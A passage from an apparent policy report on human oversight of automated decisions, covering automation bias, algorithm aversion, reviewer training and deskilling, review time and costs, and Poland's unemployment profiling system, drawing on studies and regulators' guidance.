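The Greek teachers always saw a wrong score, and the pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half the images. A system in ordinary use is usually right, which makes its errors harder to catch. If a benefits system is wrong once in 200 files and a caseworker reviews 40 files a day, she will see one error a week on average, with no sign of which file it is in.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay on industrial control rooms and flight decks, cites Mackworth's classic 1950 vigilance studies to show that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge adds that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A caseworker can likewise tick a box marked "reviewed" without taking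 in the decision on the screen.

The half-hour limit does not apply directly to case files, because each file gives the reviewer something to do, but reviewers are probably still more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera of experiments on automation bias. Participants made significantly more errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore reduce its errors but make each remaining one more likely to get past the reviewer.

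People often suggest giving operators more events to react to. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to achieve this, because operators would then stop trusting it.

### Following the system when it confirms a prejudice

Some overseers often override the system, but for the wrong people. In selective adherence, overseers follow an output when it fits a stereotype and question it when it does not. In an experiment with predictions about teachers' performance, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the cause was not excessive trust in machines.

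Judges in Kentucky showed a similar pattern after a reform gave them a default bail recommendation based on algorithmic risk scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Albright, which found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Their discretion widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. A court administrator who only counted overrides would have seen that judges were using their own judgment, but not that they were treating Black defendants more harshly.

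Discretion can also narrow such a gap. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others on a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who answer calls decide which reports to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates for Black and white children, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Knowing that people are free to override a system is evidently not enough to predict whether they will make it fairer.

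### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a system's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

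In one experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them and they could check the answer themselves. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

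The cadets were also better at telling good advisers from bad ones. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public hardly reacted to this information. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be responsible, but the cadets were also much better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice trials right against the public's 52%, which is little better than chance. People who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less and can more easily tell when it is wrong.

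Specialists are sometimes especially reluctant to take advice from algorithms. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an experiment in which 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithms than 301 lay people did. The professionals heavily discounted advice from any source. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better when they saw them.

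An overseer's aversion to an AI system matters most to a data subject when the system correctly favours her. A loan officer who distrusts a good score may refuse an applicant the software would have accepted, and the bank can describe the refusal as a careful human decision.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge thought that overseers had a more basic problem than staying attentive. A company installs an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working well. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them faster than the operator, take more factors into account and apply more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable.

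When the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear whose judgment should prevail. If the company brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no obvious reason to prefer her own. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

Automation also takes away the practice that a checker needs. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. A bank that has used credit scores for twenty years may have the same problem with loan officers who have never assessed an application without a score.

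### Files that a reviewer can read at leisure

Bainbridge was writing about processes that keep changing while the operator thinks. Her argument about real-time checking does not apply when an AI system decides a benefit claim by a fixed rule, such as an income limit. The claim stays the same while a caseworker reads it, so the caseworker can redo the calculation and prove any error.

This problem is greater for predictions. A credit score estimates whether an applicant will repay, and the file cannot contain the answer. Even with time to form her own opinion, the reviewer needs a reason to think it better than the score. The best reason is information that the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists improved when they received contextual information about the patient. A caseworker has the same kind of advantage if she knows that an applicant's income fell because of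 a temporary illness.

Field studies give some support to this more hopeful view. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child maltreatment hotline where staff saw an algorithmic risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

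Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during a real admissions round at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

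This result offers only limited support for human review. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would be a substantial advantage. The university had also introduced the score as a rough aid for setting priorities, so the officers were under little pressure to follow it. They may have weighed it wisely or largely ignored it. Still, the experiment suggests that when experts have essays, references and other material to consider, a score need not dominate their decisions.

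Overseers may also check poorly when they have the correct answer. The Greek teachers had a checklist showing what each answer was worth, but they still corrected less of the error when they thought the low score came from an AI.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The EDPS considers it a false assumption that a person and a machine will make up for each other's weaknesses, though organisations often defend human review by making it. The best evidence on this comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

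They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.23). The table shows how this second comparison varied.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
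|---|---|---|
| All | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | -0.27 | -0.44 to -0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | -0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain for creative tasks might be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The results reversed most clearly depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. This is probably because people who are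 good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

Most decisions covered by Article 22 are choices between set options, such as granting or refusing a loan, and a controller usually buys a system because it expects the system to do better than its staff. The experiments found losses in this situation, which is also the one Bainbridge described. But they mostly measured accuracy or similar measures of performance, and a human reviewer can be useful in other ways, such as by hearing what the data subject has to say. The results also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

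Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. As of 26 October 2026, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (-0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The update also leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis remains the closer guide to credit scores and similar tools.

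In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. Agarwal and colleagues go further for radiology, arguing that unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions properly, a hospital should give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. A lender that adopted this approach might make fewer mistakes, but the decisions it left to the AI would be solely automated and subject to all the legal duties that apply to such decisions.

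### What the ICO found in recruitment

Participants in laboratory experiments have to look at every case, but employers do not always get their staff to do so. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, is based on evidence the regulator gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions. The tools gave each candidate a suitability score, and hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went on to the next stage.

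The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers faced with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

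The Greek teachers read the work and still deferred to the score, whereas the hiring managers used the score to decide whose answers to read. Even an excellent judge of applications who works this way will never find out that the tool has misjudged a red candidate, because the candidate goes no further and nobody sees how well they would have done.

The employers took part voluntarily, so companies with more to hide may well have stayed away. The ICO stresses that it was not conducting an audit. It does not say how many employers had the problem, and it did not test whether candidates were wrongly rejected. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), 16 companies had acted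 on the ICO's recommendations by the time the report came out.

### What expertise, time and independence could cure

More time would probably help the hiring managers most, because they knew they should read every application but had too many to read. Time is less effective against automation bias and anchoring. When Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists only ten seconds per image, the weight of the AI's figure in their estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They abandoned a correct judgment equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 assessments each, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

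Expertise helps a reviewer recognise a wrong output, and the more experienced pathologists did rely less on the AI, but expertise does not reliably prevent missed errors. DHInsights reports on experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Doctors failed to notice that the treatment did not work, although they could see that patients recovered just as often without it. They appeared no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology deferred most, which suggests that general education and technical confidence cannot replace knowledge of how a particular system fails.

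A simple warning may help people notice an AI system's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could make mistakes reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who were not warned. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, so the warning may have made people more alert without making them better at judging its reliability.

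An independent overseer can act on her doubts, as the Polish advisers often could not, but independence does not make her doubt the system's output. Independence could reduce anchoring if she forms an opinion before she sees the score, but this may increase aversion. Participants in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues answered before they received advice, and then often rejected advice that was right. Independence does not reduce selective adherence and can make it worse, as in the example of the racist admissions overseer. A controller can detect selective adherence only by comparing how the overseer treats different groups.

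Expertise, resources and independence do not prevent the loss of vigilance. An expert with enough time and a supportive manager will still find it hard to stay alert through hundreds of correct outputs. Bainbridge proposed leaving the detection of rare faults to automatic alarms, but pointed out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. The three conditions also cannot make a reviewer better than a good model at predicting who will repay a loan if she has only the same data. She can, however, check whether the data are correct and ask what is missing from them.

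## Expertise: what an overseer must know, and what training can do

Suppose a benefits system flags a claim as possible fraud because the address field is empty. The caseworker can clear the claimant if she has enough subject knowledge to know that people who have fled a violent partner may keep their address out of official files. She will see the mistake sooner if she also understands the system and knows that it treats an empty field as suspicious. But she can only help the claimant if she understands her own task and powers, including that she may correct the record and how to do so.

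The protected address example comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft that the Dutch regulator put out for consultation that March. In another of its examples, a manager receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert is about the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system.

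People do not learn how reliable a system is by being good at their job. The ICO's draft guidance cites a British study in which police officers in London greatly overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition. Conversely, a person could complete the training that the guidance calls for, on the system's logic, limitations and risks, while knowing very little about lending.

### Could the overseer decide without the algorithm?

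The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants organisations to ask, among other things, whether their assessors could make the decision without the algorithm. An employer can test this by giving a loan officer some old applications with the scores removed. If she cannot assess them, she can only repeat the score when she has one. According to the EDPS, operators who feel unqualified to challenge a system also tend to defer to its apparent expertise.

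An officer who passes this test may still use the score badly. If she doesn't know that the score already takes an applicant's missed payments into account, she may read about them in the file and mark him down a second time. The regulator expects assessors to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, because otherwise they would in effect have to redo the whole assessment to know how much weight to give the result.

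It also asks whether assessors know basic statistics. Suppose 1% of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. A caseworker who has only heard that the system "catches 90% of fraud" will probably treat most of the flagged claimants as guilty.

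Few people know both a demanding field and the workings of a complex model. The regulator accepts that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision, and that a doctor, for example, may not be able to specialise in both. It proposes a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide about data subjects work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. In a bank, an analyst might know that the scoring model does badly with self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, and the loan officer might know how to read their accounts.

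The arrangement depends on the loan officer calling the analyst at the right moment. The analyst does not read individual applications, so the officer needs to know enough about the model to recognise a case it may handle badly. A team can therefore divide the deeper knowledge among its members, but whoever handles the case still needs some knowledge of each kind.

Sometimes nobody in the organisation knows the system well. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025) reports that organisations that answered the consultation wondered whether they could impose requirements on outside developers at all. Some respondents described certain algorithms as virtually impossible to follow. A bank can still learn from testing where a model goes wrong, even if it doesn't understand why, but somebody has to do the testing and tell the overseers the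 results.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the regulator expects assessors to have adequate AI literacy and to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and it expects controllers to provide comprehensive training. The regulator presents the guidance as practical help for organisations in its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

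### How much experience protects

The mammography experiment that the EDPS cites is one of the few that show how much knowledge of the field protects against a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

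| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Beginners did almost as well as the very experienced radiologists when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to pay for experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, though they still got most of these mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced group did little better than the beginners, so it may take many years of practice to gain much protection against wrong suggestions, but this is only a guess because the 27 participants were split into three groups.

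The effect would probably be a different size in a real clinic than in the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare their participants with radiologists working without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* points out, so some of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions may just have been hard to rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the 40 mammograms, which should have made the radiologists suspicious. They would have less reason to doubt a product that makes far fewer errors.

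A later mammography study suggests why knowledge may fail to help. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. A radiologist may know what a tumour looks like and still miss one in a part of the image she barely looks at.

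Other medical studies also find that juniors are more vulnerable to automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which simulated breast cancer risk assessment, found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among doctors in the later of two stages of radiology training. Only 20 doctors took part, so the true figure could be quite different, but the direction agrees with the mammography results. A controller that gives oversight to its newest and cheapest staff is choosing the people least likely to notice an error.

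### Does a course on AI help?

It is easier to give overseers a course than years of experience. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw unaltered recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

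*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with unaltered LLM recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

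These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received good advice. If the errors did harm only in the cases where they occurred, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. The doctors did not have to use the recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

The doctors in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so the trial could not show how untrained doctors would have done. Measuring the effect would require assigning some doctors to the course and others to no course, then giving both groups the same flawed advice. Until someone does this, a controller that cites its training programme as proof of good oversight is relying on an effect that the trial did not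 measure.

### What to teach

Courts and regulators still expect training. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens mentions an Austrian case in which the court required the controller to train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The Pakistani doctors often adopted the errors despite lessons in critical evaluation, so the content of the training probably matters more than whether it took place.

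The regulator's list of topics is mostly about the particular system the overseer will use. She should be able to say which inputs matter most, how the output changes when one of them changes, which groups the system flags more often and how often the system is wrong. She should recognise an output that is likely to be incorrect. She should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting one, which makes it harder to approve outputs without thinking.

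Such details are more useful than a general warning. In the experiment described earlier, participants who were warned noticed more errors but were no better at judging how often the AI was wrong. Telling a loan officer that the model underrates people who recently moved to the country helps her choose which of today's 40 applications to read twice, while telling her that "the model can make mistakes" does not. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch also recommends teaching users how a system reasons.

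Overseers should also practise on real failures. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to establish the AI's credibility, and a supplier's demonstration in which everything works probably has the same effect on new staff. A trainer could instead use past files in which the system was wrong, mixed with files in which it was right because trainees who see only errors might learn to reject everything. The trainer would tell them how they did after each file. Real errors are better than invented ones because trainers tend to invent obvious errors, whereas the errors that overseers miss usually look plausible.

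Medical schools have begun to combine lectures with exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. The argument for practice with real failures still rests mostly on common sense. The Pakistani trial compared the effects of good and bad advice and did not compare different kinds of training.

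Training can also discourage overseers from intervening. Employment office advisers using the Polish profiling system had the power to change a job seeker's category. During the pilot, however, a trainer who had helped to design the system warned them not to correct the profiles, "because the Ministry will check it", and said that they would have to explain themselves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants courses to cover how to reject an output and to state explicitly that staff will not suffer for doing so. It also warns against presenting the algorithm as infallible or instructing assessors to serve the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers.

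An overseer's knowledge of a system goes out of date when the system changes. Suppose she knows that a credit model underrates part-time workers and routinely corrects for it. If the developer fixes the fault and nobody tells her, she will keep correcting for it and approve part-time workers who cannot afford their loans. The Dutch regulator suggests refresher courses, but an annual course could leave her working from old information for months. It would be safer to retrain her with every significant update and whenever the law or the type of applicant changes.

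The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme example of what can happen when qualified pilots know too little about a particular system. Its software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding it partly to inadequate training and a lack of transparency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Controllers have some freedom in how they document overseers' expertise and training. *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), a Dutch guide, reports the European Commission's view that the AI Act's literacy duty does not require organisations to measure each employee's level or obtain certificates. Under this view, however, a demonstrable lack of AI literacy can count against an organisation when an authority assesses an incident. A course attendance list would probably not satisfy most investigators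 if none of the attendees could say when the system fails.

### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills that automation took over. Some of the best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

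Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done on days without AI. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

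The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the centres performed almost twice as many of the examinations studied. Even on the days with AI, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had any AI. They may have become less careful in general. The patients may also have been different, or the doctors may have been working faster, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

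A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not statistically significantly different from the starting rate.

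Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and their findings can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their own trial has weaknesses too. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and doctors may improve over two years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

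Learning with AI from the start need not harm later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with and without AI. Those who had trained with it scored better on quality measures, although the study covered only six doctors.

The Polish situation is more relevant to overseers, because a loan officer uses the score every day and nobody takes it away. Her position may be worse than the doctors', because a doctor using the AI still has to steer the camera and search the bowel, and so keeps practising, while an officer who reads a score and clicks "approve" doesn't practise assessing applications at all. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly giving assessors a decision to make entirely without the algorithm. This would keep the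 skill in use and let the employer check that its staff could still decide on their own.

### When the system is better than the overseer

Training will not make an overseer better than a system that outperforms the experts in her field. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes one such system, MAI-DxO, the subject of a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

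Suppose one of these physicians oversees the AI and replaces its diagnosis with her own whenever they differ. If their errors are independent, then in 100 hard cases she would correct the AI about 6 times (0.36 × 0.17) and replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one about 53 times (0.83 × 0.64). She would introduce about nine errors for every one she corrected. For the emergency cases the figures are about 9 and 42, which is still more than four errors introduced for every one corrected. The ratio is worse if the cases the AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for her, which is likely.

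Giving experts access to a better system does not solve the problem. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access to the model made little use of its better answers.

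An overseer in this position can check whether the data are right and find out what the file leaves out. She should not try to repeat the system's judgment from the same data. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, a misplaced comma turns an ordinary amount into apparent evidence of fraud, and a person would quickly recognise the typing error. In another, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee who clocked in later than his colleagues, and the assessor sees that he had a dentist appointment. An overseer needs no special talent for prediction to correct either mistake, and a system that predicts perfectly from the data it has would still make both.

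People are not naturally good at noticing what is missing. PPC Land reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation warned that assessors concentrate on the information in front of them and forget the rest. An overseer may have to contact the data subject to learn about an illness or a missing document. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cautions that people may find such questions unpleasant and that the law limits how much data a controller may collect.

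This suggests a rule that overseers should override the system only when they can name information it lacks. The rule would prevent most of the harmful overrides in the calculation above, but it would also exclude some good ones. The regulator describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes that he lacks leadership qualities, although an algorithm has given him a 9 based on his cover letter. Meeting him gave her extra information, but she may find it hard to put into words and start to doubt herself. The controller would lose her judgment if it accepted only documented facts as reasons for an override, but accepting any impression would allow overrides based on prejudice.

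A system that is better on average can still be worse for a recognisable kind of case. The EDPS gives the example of benefit claims in which income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or in which nobody has documented the claimant's hardship. It recommends that the system alert a person to such claims and hand them over where necessary, but warns that systems often fail to detect when they have reached their limits. When that happens, the overseer has to recognise these claims herself, so she needs to know the system's record of failures. This knowledge becomes more valuable, relative to knowledge of the field, as systems come to outperform the people who check them.

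An overseer has an advantage in finding missing facts only if the system has to work from a fixed file. A loan officer, for example, can call an applicant about something missing from the data used to calculate a credit score. But MAI-DxO asked questions and ordered tests itself, and it did better than physicians who could do the same. If a lender used a system that questioned applicants and requested documents, its loan officers might add little beyond what applicants would tell only a person. The lender would have to find out whether this was enough to change any decisions.

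## Resources: time, information and the means to change a decision

An overseer who suspects that a file is incomplete needs time to find out what is missing. She also needs access to the data behind the system's output, the reasons for that output, a way to correct mistakes, and a colleague to ask when she is unsure. The controller has to pay for all of this, although controllers usually automate to save money.

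### Minutes per case

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week, and its caseworkers spend 15 minutes deciding each one. The office then buys a system that recommends a decision on each claim, which the caseworkers only have to review. The table shows how much staff time reviews of different lengths would take.

| Minutes per claim | Hours per week | Full-time staff at 35 hours | Cost per year at £35 an hour |
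|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 333 | about 10 | £0.6 million |
| 6 | 1,000 | about 29 | £1.8 million |
| 15 (no system) | 2,500 | about 71 | £4.6 million |

The hourly rate is the ICO's figure for a manager's time, including non-wage costs, from its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Caseworkers would probably cost less. But the office would need more people than the table shows, because nobody reviews claims for all 35 hours of a working week, and staff take holidays and fall ill.

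If managers justified the purchase by promising to cut about 60 posts, they can keep that promise only if reviews take two minutes. Each extra minute per claim adds 167 hours of work a week, which would occupy nearly five full-time caseworkers. A team leader who wants more careful reviews therefore has to ask for some of the staff the system was bought to replace. The office's budget also leaves out much of the harm caused by hasty reviews. The ICO notes that when automated decisions go wrong, the people affected often face delays, stress or unfair outcomes.

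When the ICO estimated the cost of reading its own guidance, it assumed that a manager reads 75 words a minute. That is slow, but the guidance is difficult text, and so are many case files. At the same pace, a caseworker would read 150 words in two minutes and 450 in six, with no time left to think.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that no single amount of time is right for every decision. In an example from the EDPS, an operator can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Social media moderators often get only seconds to make the harder kind of judgment.

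An office can also give more time to the claims its system is less sure about. The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence score, which helps operators judge how reliable an output is. If the benefits system marked 1,000 of the 10,000 claims as doubtful, caseworkers could spend 15 minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the others. This would take 400 hours a week, or about 11 full-time staff. However, a claim the system gets wrong with high confidence would receive only one minute, and a regulator might not accept that as meaningful involvement.

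Official figures on the cost of human review are hard to find. The ICO estimates that reading its guidance once will cost each organisation £111, but it does not estimate the cost of the staff who review decisions. It also lists costs such as updating internal processes, keeping records and handling people's requests, without giving amounts, and attributes most of them to the legislation rather than to its guidance. In the same document, it quotes a government estimate that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, but it gives no figure for the cost of checking the claims they flag.

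### How Poland sorted its unemployed

The Polish profiling system is one of the few for which researchers have published both review times and override rates. From 2014, almost 350 local job centres had to use it for every unemployed person. Cutting costs was among the main reasons for introducing it, according to GISWatch. The labour ministry kept the scoring secret, but a news site published leaked documents, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to the algorithm in court. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska of the University of Warsaw used this material to work out how the system assessed people.

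The system used 24 questions. The software filled in eight from existing records, such as the person's age, sex and length of unemployment, and an adviser filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was less employable. For example, registering mainly to get help finding work scored 0 points, while registering mainly for health insurance scored 4.

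| Category | Points | What the job seeker could get |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 22 | Mainly help finding vacancies, and some other services if justified |
| Second | 23 to 59 | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| Third | 60 to 155 | None of the regular programmes |

Every woman received one point for being a woman. A man who scored 59 was in the second category and could apply for training, but a woman who gave the same answers scored 60 and could not. In theory, people in the third category could use special programmes or outside contractors, but few job centres offered either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The category's one advantage was free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

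Job seekers could not appeal against their category, so they depended on the adviser to correct a mistake. An earlier paper by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cites ministry figures showing that 49.3% of advisers had changed a category at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58% of all categories. The latter figure comes from the system's early period. The two researchers later put the share at below 4%, which is still low for a tool that many advisers disliked.

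### Why the advisers rarely changed a category

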